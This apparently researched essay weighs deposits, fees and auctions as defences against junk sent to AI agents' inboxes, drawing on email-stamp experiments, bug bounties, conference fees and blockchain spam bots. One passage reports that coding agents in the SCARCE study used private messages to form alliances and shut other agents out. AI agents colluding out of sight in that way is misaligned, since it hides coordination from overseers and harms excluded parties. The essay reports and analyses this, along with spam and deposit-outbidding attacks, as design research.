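The refund rule is expensive for honest senders when an inbox is crowded. If nine senders pay deposits and the recipient reads only four messages, five senders lose their money however good their messages are. If the choir gains half a cent when someone reads its announcement, it will risk a deposit of at most 0.4 cents, compared with about 17 cents when it loses 3% of its deposits. The caterer's limit falls from $16.70 to 40 cents.

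Neither method kept out offers that the recipient couldn't afford. In another version of the test, agents had to compare prices with a private budget. When the model chose four messages, it picked unaffordable offers and wanted ones equally often, 96% of the time, and used the budget only when it replied.

Sreedhar and colleagues didn't test messages designed to manipulate the model's choice, so the 77% applies only to honest senders. Clever wording can't get a message ahead of one with a deposit, which is an advantage over letting the model choose. But a manipulator who posts the deposit still gets the agent to read the message.

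### Attackers who post more

Sreedhar and colleagues tested three deposit sizes for an attacker. When the attacker posted half the required amount, its messages stayed behind those with the full deposit, so it gained nothing. When it matched the requirement, its messages had the same priority as genuine ones, and the agent went back to reading in arrival order. When it posted double, its messages went to the front and used up the agent's reading capacity, so the agent read no genuine requests.

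Posting double the required deposit can be a very cheap way to crowd out other messages. If the required deposit is five cents and an agent reads eight messages per step, the attacker needs only eight messages with ten cents each. If the agent replies "no" to each and that counts as an answer, the attacker gets all 80 cents back and can reuse them at the next step. Genuine senders lose their deposits because their messages go unread. If the recipient kept deposits on junk instead, the attack would cost 80 cents per agent per step, or $19.20 per step to block requests to all 24 relevant agents.

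A platform could ignore any amount above the required deposit and let the agent pick at random among messages that include the deposit. An attacker could still reduce a genuine request's chance of being picked to 8% by sending 100 messages. But about 92 of those would go unread, so the attacker would lose about $4.60 at each step under the same refund rule.

The simulated agents kept the same rules throughout, but genuine senders could respond to an attack by raising their own deposits. Similarly, blockchain users pay a fee for each transaction, and those who pay more usually go first. *Stressing Out* (Baqer, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied a spam campaign on Bitcoin and estimated that 23% of transactions were spam during its worst ten days. Other users' average fees rose from 11 to 17 cents per kilobyte, and they had to wait longer.

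An attacker with enough to gain can afford to keep everyone else out for a short time. In Fomo3D, a game on Ethereum, the last person to buy a ticket before a timer ran out won the pot. *SoK: Transparent Dishonesty* (2019) describes how the winner in August 2018 bought a ticket near the end, then sent transactions with high fees to unrelated programs, which left no room for other people's purchases. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) reports that the attack lasted for 66 consecutive blocks, the batches in which Ethereum processes transactions. The prize was worth about $2.1 million. The attacker never got the fees back, but if they had been refundable deposits, the attack might have cost almost nothing.

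### When only some agents put deposits first

In another test, only some agents read deposit-backed mail first, while the others read mail in the order it arrived. Sreedhar and colleagues based the contacts between agents on real email records from 1,005 people. In a direct search, the requester looked up the best matches in a directory and wrote to them. In a forwarded search, the requester wrote to four contacts. Each recipient could pass the request to two more, and so on for up to four or five steps.

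When half the agents put deposits first, direct search found 42% as many relevant agents as when all of them did. For forwarded search, the figure was only 5%.

The spam was again heavy enough that agents reading in arrival order missed every request. So if half the agents put messages with deposits first, a direct request has about a 50% chance of being read. A forwarded request gets through only if every agent along the way reads it. If a fraction f of agents put messages with deposits first and the request takes h steps, its chance of getting through is roughly fʰ. The average here was 3.7 steps, which gives 0.5³·⁷, or about 8%.

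| Agents that put deposits first | Direct, by the formula | Direct, in the simulation | Forwarded, by the formula | Forwarded, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 22% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 5% |
| 75% | 75% | 73% | 34% | 28% |

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes a single route to each agent. The simulated figures are averages over three societies. On a network of 50 agents, forwarded search kept 26% of the full result at half adoption, about twice what the formula predicts, probably because several routes led to the same agent. On the larger network, the formula implies that about 94% of agents would have to put deposits first to keep 80% of the full result.

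Chains of people break in the same way. *Modeling spatial social complex networks for dynamical processes* (2017) applies this formula to an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which people tried to get a message to a stranger through acquaintances. It estimates that 38% of people dropped out at each step, so about 17% of chains would survive 3.7 steps. *On Small-World Networks* (2021) reports that 384 of 24,163 chains reached their target in a later experiment with email.

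Filters also did worse when requests had to be forwarded. With heavy spam, agents that sorted messages into folders achieved 21–26% of what unlimited reading would have in a direct search, but only 4–10% in a forwarded one. The model often put genuine requests in the junk folder, even when there was no spam. Deposits avoided this mistake because the agents didn't have to interpret a message before deciding whether to read it.

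The agents that forward a request would have to post most of the deposits, though. If a request goes to four agents and each recipient passes it to two more, four steps produce 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 messages. At five cents each, the deposits total $3, of which the requester posts only 20 cents. The other agents would have to risk their owners' money on a stranger's request, and many owners would probably forbid it.

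The test also assumes that genuine senders post deposits even when few recipients look for them. Email senders had little reason to attach stamps in that situation.

### Auctions for attention

A fixed deposit doesn't let senders show how much a message matters to them. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, had agents bid for the right to speak while they solved problems together. The auction works as follows:

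1. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The agent's bid depends on the predicted value per token.
2. The auctioneer selects the messages with the highest total bids that fit within a limit on tokens.
3. Each winner's payment equals what its message cost the other bidders. If there is room for only one message and the two highest bids are 5 and 3, the winner pays 3.
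4. The payment reduces the agent's reward during training, so it learns not to speak unless its message is worth the space.

The agents answered 96.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly using 6.2 million tokens, while an earlier method without an auction got 92.5% using 26 million. When Fan and colleagues removed the payment from the reward, average token use across two tests nearly doubled and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 88.3%. Agents stayed silent 33–40% of the time when their token budget was tight, and 3–6% of the time when it was ample.

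These results are good evidence that a penalty for speaking can improve communication within a team. But all the agents shared a reward for the team's success, so none of them benefited from distracting the others. The penalty was also only part of a training score, so no one lost money.

Agents with different owners don't share a token bill either. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) tested a shorter notation for negotiations between models from different companies. For one pair, when most of the earlier conversation was billed at a discount, one side's costs fell by about a third while the other's rose by 7%. If the side that saved money cared only about its own bill, it would have adopted the notation despite the other side's increase.

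*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of payment to users who don't share a goal. The users send requests to a busy language model, bid for earlier service and pay for the delay they cause others. When the values of their requests were unrelated, this increased the total value to users by 12–18.6% compared with an order that ignored bids. The average wait hardly changed.

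If an inbox used this rule, an attacker would pay for the harm it did to other senders. Taking all eight places from caterers who each bid 50 cents would cost $4, with no refund. But taking them from eight choirs that each bid half a cent would cost only four cents, so the rule gives the least protection to senders who can't bid much. As with postage, the choirs would also pay for messages that readers welcomed.

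An auction doesn't deter junk when the inbox isn't crowded. If an agent can read ten messages and only six arrive, even a bid of zero wins a place. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a market where agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. When there was only one possible buyer, that buyer bid as little as it could, and the agents that had done the earlier work couldn't cover their costs. A minimum bid could keep zero bids out of an inbox.

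Bidding also requires agents to know what a message is worth. Gemp and colleagues trained a separate small network to set each agent's bids, because language models are bad at estimating their own chances of success and token costs. Agents need to make similar estimates when they post deposits.

Agents may also make deals that change how an auction works. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents bid credits for time on a shared computer. Some of the newer models used private messages to form alliances or agree to take turns, and occasionally shut others out. With one model, GLM-5.3, alliances formed in 27% of rounds when the agents could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't.

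One of the five agents sometimes started with 1,500 credits while the others had 1,000. In runs with GLM-5.3, the richer agent won first place in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two-thirds of its credits left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. Its advantage faded because it had spent its credits. A rich sender that keeps getting its deposits back could stay at the front of the queue indefinitely.

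## What happened where people must pay or stake to submit

### Email stamps in the laboratory

*Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reported two of the email-stamp experiments that Loder and colleagues cite as evidence that a price makes senders more selective. In both laboratory experiments, people had to decide whether a message was worth the price of a stamp. Nobody made a similar decision about deposits in the simulated society, more than twenty years later.

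Yale Daily News describes a set-up in which groups of participants, including some Yale undergraduates, worked on an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and speed. They could email each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate for email, while others paid a small amount per message sent.

Players who paid per message wrote to fewer people and read a larger share of the messages they received. They also earned less from the game, and Sunder thought the price of email might be the reason.

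The sender's rule explains why the charge per message reduced traffic more than the flat fee did. Senders have already paid the flat fee when they decide whether to write another message.

But the players were all writing about the same crossword, so there was probably little junk for the charge to remove. If players kept their own winnings, someone who knew an answer had to pay to send it while the recipient earned the money, so some helpful messages would have gone unsent. Players might have sent those messages if the charge had been a deposit that a grateful recipient could return, but the experiments tested only postage.

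*Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005), a later version of the study, again reports that recipients did not treat postage as a sign of importance. An experiment inside a large company had a different result. Byron Reeves and others gave workers a synthetic currency to attach to their emails (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2008). The amount attached made a statistically significant difference to how quickly recipients opened a message, according to a summary quoted by Ascher (2008).

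This may be because the workers traded this currency among themselves, so recipients gained something by opening a message with a lot of it attached. As colleagues, they also had less reason than strangers to mislead each other about what was urgent.

### A dollar a year to post

In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) began charging $1 a year to people who created accounts on its website in New Zealand and the Philippines (X's *Not A Bot*, 2023). They also had to verify a phone number. Those who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts, according to Hypertext. X told Fortune (2023) that the fee was meant to reduce spam and manipulation and was "not a profit driver".

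Whether a fee of a dollar a year deters abuse depends on how much each post earns and how long the account lasts. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned 0.0008 cents per message. At that rate, a spammer would need 125,000 posts to earn back the dollar, while a phisher who expects to make $1 per message would need only one.

X promised to share the results soon. Even if spam had dropped sharply, it would have been hard to tell whether the fee was responsible, because X introduced the phone check at the same time. Spammers could also avoid both by using an existing account or opening one in another country.

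### Bug bounties that stopped paying

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw in a piece of software. Language models have made it easy to write plausible reports. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would immediately ban anyone who submitted a report it judged to be worthless AI output. "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). The project ended its cash rewards in January 2026, according to the security company Sophos.

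Turso, which develops a database, ended its $1,000 bounty in May 2026. Pico (2026), in *The Turso bounty death*, reports that Turso had paid five researchers for real bugs before automated submissions made reviewing too expensive. Some of the false reports were deliberate frauds, in which people had corrupted database files by hand or changed the source code to produce a fault. (Pico's company sells a reputation system for agents, so it has an interest in arguing that free submission can't work.)

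Some of the five successful researchers had also used language models, so a ban on AI would have excluded people Turso wanted to hear from. This wasn't obvious a year earlier, when Stenberg said that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. In July 2026, The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* reported that agents were good at finding flaws in Ethereum's software, but that most of the flaws they reported weren't real.

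Pico estimates that a false report takes minutes to generate and hours to review. Suppose a report costs 50 cents in tokens to produce and $200 of a programmer's time to check. With a $1,000 reward, sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 2,000 identifies a real bug. At that break-even rate, Turso would spend $400,000 on checking for each real bug.

Ending the reward removes most of the sender's gain and requires no payment system or rulings on deposits. But it also leaves people who need the money with no reason to look for bugs. Other programmes kept their rewards and asked for better evidence. GitHub tells researchers to produce a working proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real, before they submit a report. It has also changed how it rewards low-risk findings. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and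 AI filters at companies that run bounty programmes for others. One of them, HackerOne, said it had recently seen more AI-assisted reports of higher quality.

### A $250 deposit

Sherlock, a company that checks the software of blockchain projects, takes deposits on bug reports, as Stenberg wished he could. In October 2025, Sherlock set out its terms in *Web3 Bug Bounty Programs Explained*: a stake of $250 for each report, which the researcher gets back if the report is valid. Sherlock now says that most of its programmes require a deposit and that the amount varies.

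If a report has a chance q of being right, the reward is R and the deposit is D, a sender who doesn't mind risk will submit it when qR is greater than (1 − q)D. This means that q has to be greater than

D/(R + D)

The table shows the lowest chance of success at which submitting a report pays. The only cost without a deposit is the 50 cents in tokens, which the figures with a deposit leave out.

| Reward | No deposit | $100 deposit | $250 deposit |
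|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, as at Turso | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| $1,650, about the average for a valid report on Sophos's firewall in 2025 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 8 |
| $200,000, which Sherlock suggested to one client for a critical flaw | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 800 |

A $250 deposit would have stopped nearly all the guesswork at Turso. It is a much weaker deterrent to someone seeking a $200,000 bounty, who could be wrong 799 times out of 800 without losing money. Bounties for the most dangerous flaws therefore need the largest deposits, but discouraging reports of those flaws would also do a company the most harm.

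Even if a deposit deters no one, it can pay for review. In its proposal to Superfluid, a blockchain project, Sherlock said the deposit pays its auditors to examine the report. If a review costs $200, each lost deposit more than covers it. At Turso's reward, senders who were right one time in five would submit five reports for each real bug. Reviewing all five would cost $1,000, which the four lost deposits would cover. A deposit that covers the cost of reading can keep an inbox open even if many bad messages still arrive, though good reports may have to wait behind them.

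Sherlock also says the deposit filters out low-quality reports. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a sales pitch that gives no before-and-after counts. Sherlock's senior auditors check reports before passing them to the client, so the client would see fewer bad ones even if the deposit deterred nobody.

### What counts as a valid report

Reviewers can decide more easily whether to return a deposit on a bug report than one on a catering offer, because they can run the software and see whether the fault occurs. This test will also let a careful reviewer catch fraud, such as a doctored database file, before paying the reward or returning the deposit.

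Even so, honest researchers can lose their deposits. Under Sherlock's rules, a researcher never gets the deposit back for a flaw that was publicly known or that appeared in an earlier audit, so one who missed an old report loses $250 for describing a real problem. Under its *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, a duplicate of an earlier submission earns no reward, even if the client hasn't fixed the flaw yet. Two reports with the same underlying cause can count as duplicates even if they concern different parts of the software. As more researchers use similar AI tools, more of them will probably find the same flaw at about the same time.

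The client makes the final decision, and rejecting a valid report could save it the whole reward. Sherlock tries to limit this by requiring clear evidence for any claim that a flaw was already known. The deposit matters little in such a dispute, since a researcher who has found a critical flaw could lose a $200,000 reward as well as the $250 deposit.

The deposit matters more for small bugs. Suppose a researcher is 50% sure of a bug worth $200. The expected reward is $100 and the expected loss is $125, so the report isn't worth submitting. Losing the report may not matter much to the client, but several minor bugs can sometimes combine into a serious one.

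Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an earnest attempt, even if they were wrong. Cohen expects that people may argue about what counts as earnest, in which case the deposit might have to become a fee.

That difficulty is greater with AI-written reports, because a language model can make a wild guess look like careful work. Suppose the reward is $1,000, the deposit is $100, and reviewers return the deposit on 80% of wrong reports because they seem earnest. The deposit would then deter only senders with less than about a 1-in-51 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 11 if every wrong report forfeited the deposit. The refunds would reduce losses for honest researchers and for senders of polished guesses.

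Readers of *Death by a thousand slops*, one of Stenberg's posts about AI-written reports, suggested similar ideas in the comments. One wanted to charge a small amount and return it with the bounty, so that people who hadn't reproduced the bug would lose money. Another would charge only new users with little reputation, and either return the fee for a valid report or spend it on fixing real flaws. Exempting established researchers, as the attention bond exempts known senders, spares them from tying up money in deposits.

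### A fee that nobody receives

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, requires postage for reports to its bug bounty. To submit one, a researcher must destroy a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, by sending it where nobody can spend it. The foundation gives no refunds, even for valid reports, and discards any report without a reproducible proof of concept.

Because the money is destroyed, nobody has to hold it or decide who gets it, and the Foundation can't profit by rejecting good reports. The charge also matters little to someone with a real flaw to report. According to the Ethereum Foundation, rewards range from up to $2,000 for low-risk flaws to $1 million for critical ones. Even a $20 charge would be only 1% of a $2,000 reward.

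For the same reason, requiring $20 a report can do little to stop people from gambling on a large reward. A sender hoping for $1 million breaks even with one success in 50,000. The required proof of concept is probably a more serious obstacle. For most targets, it has to show the flaw working on a small private copy of the network or in a test that a reviewer can repeat, and it can't depend on impossible conditions.

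In written instructions, the Foundation tells AI agents that help with reports to check that the target is covered, reproduce the fault and reject reports that rely on impossible conditions. An agent that follows these instructions will save its owner the charge and the Foundation a review. But an owner who wants to send thousands of guesses can tell the agent to ignore the instructions.

The Ethereum Foundation warns on the submission page that replies may be slow "due to a large increase in reports". It doesn't say whether the increase came before or after the charge, so the increase may have prompted the charge or occurred despite it. Either way, the charge hasn't been enough to prevent delays.

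### A fee for conference papers

Conference reviewers have much the same problem as bug reviewers, but they have no quick way to test whether a paper is good. IJCAI, one of the main AI research conferences, tried charging for submissions in 2026, when it met jointly with its European counterpart, ECAI. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 per paper, unless none of the paper's authors was named on another submission.

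Under this rule, someone who submits one paper alone pays nothing, but if they submit two, both lose the exemption and the total is $200. Papers by different people also lose the exemption if they share an author. If a professor's name is on ten students' papers, the fees total $1,000, even if each student wrote only one.

At the prices used earlier, a language model can write a 10,000-token paper for 30 cents, so the fee is more than 300 times the cost of writing. If acceptance is worth $2,000 to a paper's authors, paying the fee is worthwhile only when the paper has more than a 5% chance of acceptance. That would discourage someone from submitting dozens of poor papers under one name, but it wouldn't affect someone who put a different name on each, because every paper would then be exempt.

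The fee goes to reviewers, but they gain nothing by rejecting a paper, which avoids the main weakness of the attention bond. They qualify for benefits by reviewing on time, taking part in discussions and meeting other standards. IJCAI-ECAI 2026 gives these benefits as gold, silver and bronze discounts on early registration for the main conference, so they are probably worth little to a reviewer who doesn't attend.

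Refunding the fee when a paper is accepted would make it a deposit, but a poor one. If a conference accepts one paper in five, researchers who submit serious work would still lose most of their deposits. To avoid this, the organisers would have to distinguish papers that weren't good enough from papers that should never have been submitted, and anyone whose paper was rejected would have a $100 incentive to dispute the decision.

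IJCAI-ECAI planned to assess the results. It introduced the fee and the reviewer rewards together, so any improvement in the reviews could come from better-motivated reviewers, fewer submissions or both.

### Bots that pay and keep sending

The most detailed figures on automated senders that pay a charge come from low-cost blockchains built on top of Ethereum. Senders there pay a fee for every transaction, but bots still send huge numbers of transactions that accomplish nothing. Flashbots, a company that studies and designs markets for blockchain transaction order, examined the problem in early 2025. Its *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes one bot on the Base network that makes about 350 failed attempts for every successful trade.

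The bots look for an asset that is priced differently on two exchanges, so they can buy it on one and sell it for more on the other. Base keeps pending transactions private to protect its users from traders who would jump ahead of them. A bot can therefore see a price difference only after it has appeared in a block, and by then a competitor has usually taken the profit. So the bot keeps sending small programs that check prices at the moment they run. If a program finds a profitable trade, it makes it. Otherwise it stops, after using some of the network's capacity to read a few prices.

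In Flashbots' example, a bot made 350 failed attempts for one successful trade, which earned 12 cents and paid 2 cents in fees. If the strategy was profitable, the failed attempts cost no more than the remaining 10 cents, or about 0.03 cents each. An extra charge of 0.03 cents per transaction would then remove the profit, and ordinary users, who pay around one cent, would hardly notice it. However, these figures describe a single trade, and the bot could respond by making fewer attempts and choosing those more likely to succeed.

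Flashbots measured how much of two networks the bots used:

| Network | Share of computation | Share of fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | 57% | 9% |
| Base, February 2025 | 56% | 14% |

Category Labs, another blockchain research company, gives a lower overall figure. Its article *Blockspace Under Pressure* reports that speculative transactions used about a quarter of the computation on major networks in 2025. The research paper of the same name behind that article (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share can exceed half at times, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

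Adding capacity didn't solve the problem. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased the computation it could process each second by more than 70%, and the bots used almost all of the increase. Other people's use began to grow with capacity only after February, as speculative trading in novelty coins declined. Flashbots links these two changes, which suggests the bots became less of a burden because there was less to gain, not because sending became more expensive.

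The same could happen with an inbox for AI agents. If agents can read twice as many messages for the same money, senders may use the extra capacity for offers that weren't worth sending before.

A deposit could work better than a fee here, but only while the bots' transactions are easy to recognise. Flashbots counts a transaction as spam if it checks prices at least four times without transferring any tokens. If a network kept the deposit on every such transaction, the bot would lose 350 deposits for each success, while most ordinary users would lose none. A rule this clear is easy to enforce, but a program can also learn exactly how to satisfy it. Flashbots points out that the bots could easily pass the test by transferring some tokens.

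Operators can also get around such rules by changing names. Flashbots traced the profits of bots on Base and found that two operators were behind more than 80% of the spam, though the bots seemed to belong to many. A network that limited each program separately would have missed this. Limits on messages from agents have the same weakness unless the platform can tell which agents share an owner.

Flashbots recommends letting the bots see pending transactions under controlled conditions and bid openly for a place in the block. Flashbots develops such auctions, so it has an interest in recommending them. It says the bots send so many transactions because sending is the only way to find out whether a trade exists. *To Wait or To Probe*, a later post on the Flashbots forum, similarly attributes this strategy to fast blocks, low fees and limited information. Limited information also explains some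 unwanted messages. The caterer's agent writes to offices with canteens because it can't otherwise tell which offices have them. A public note saying "we have a canteen" would prevent those messages without charging anyone.

Low fees also make manipulation cheaper. In address poisoning, a swindler makes a tiny payment from an account whose address resembles one the victim uses, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong address from their payment history. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter*, a 2026 forum post, argues that fees close to zero let people do this on an industrial scale. If one attempt in 100,000 leads someone to send the swindler $1,000, each attempt earns one cent on average. The charge of 0.03 cents that would stop the trading bot would barely reduce that profit.

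The bots' demand also raises fees. According to Flashbots, the higher fees price out uses such as very small payments between agents. At one cent per transfer, the choir in the earlier examples couldn't afford to move each deposit separately.

### How the charges compare

The charges range from a fraction of a cent to $250, but that says little about how strict they are. A more useful comparison is between the charge and what a successful submission can earn:

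| Case | Charge | Possible gain | When the sender gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword experiment | A small amount per message | A share of the game's winnings | Never |
| X | $1 a year | From almost nothing to a successful fraud | Never |
| Sherlock | $250 in 2025 | $200,000 in one proposal | If the report is valid |
| Ethereum Foundation | A small amount of ether | Up to $1 million | Never |
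| IJCAI-ECAI | $100 per paper, with exemptions | Publication at a major conference | Never |
| Bots on Base | At most about 0.03 cents per failed attempt, if the strategy pays | 12 cents in one trade | Never |

The bot on Base keeps going with about one success in 350 attempts, while someone who posts $250 in the hope of winning $200,000 can keep going with one in 800. The deposit sounds much more severe, but a patient gambler could accept worse odds than the bot does. The deposit is practical because it pays for the review, whereas the bots pay much less than their share of the cost of running the network.

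Most of these organisations gave no refunds, so they didn't have to decide who deserved one. Sherlock can offer refunds because expert reviewers can test a report and the deposit is large enough to pay for their time. Reviewers couldn't test a catering offer in the same way, and a five-cent deposit wouldn't pay for their time. Sherlock's experience is therefore better evidence for large deposits on checkable claims than for small deposits on ordinary messages from strangers.

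The effect on legitimate senders is the least well measured. Only the crossword experiment compared what people earned under different charges, and those who paid for each message earned less. A bounty programme can measure a drop in bad reports, but it can't count the good reports that researchers never sent because they didn't have $250. Free entry can also end up excluding good researchers. Turso's bounty was free to enter, and it closed to everyone, including researchers like those who had found its five real bugs. If a deposit had prevented two of those five bug reports, Turso might still have been better off with the other three.
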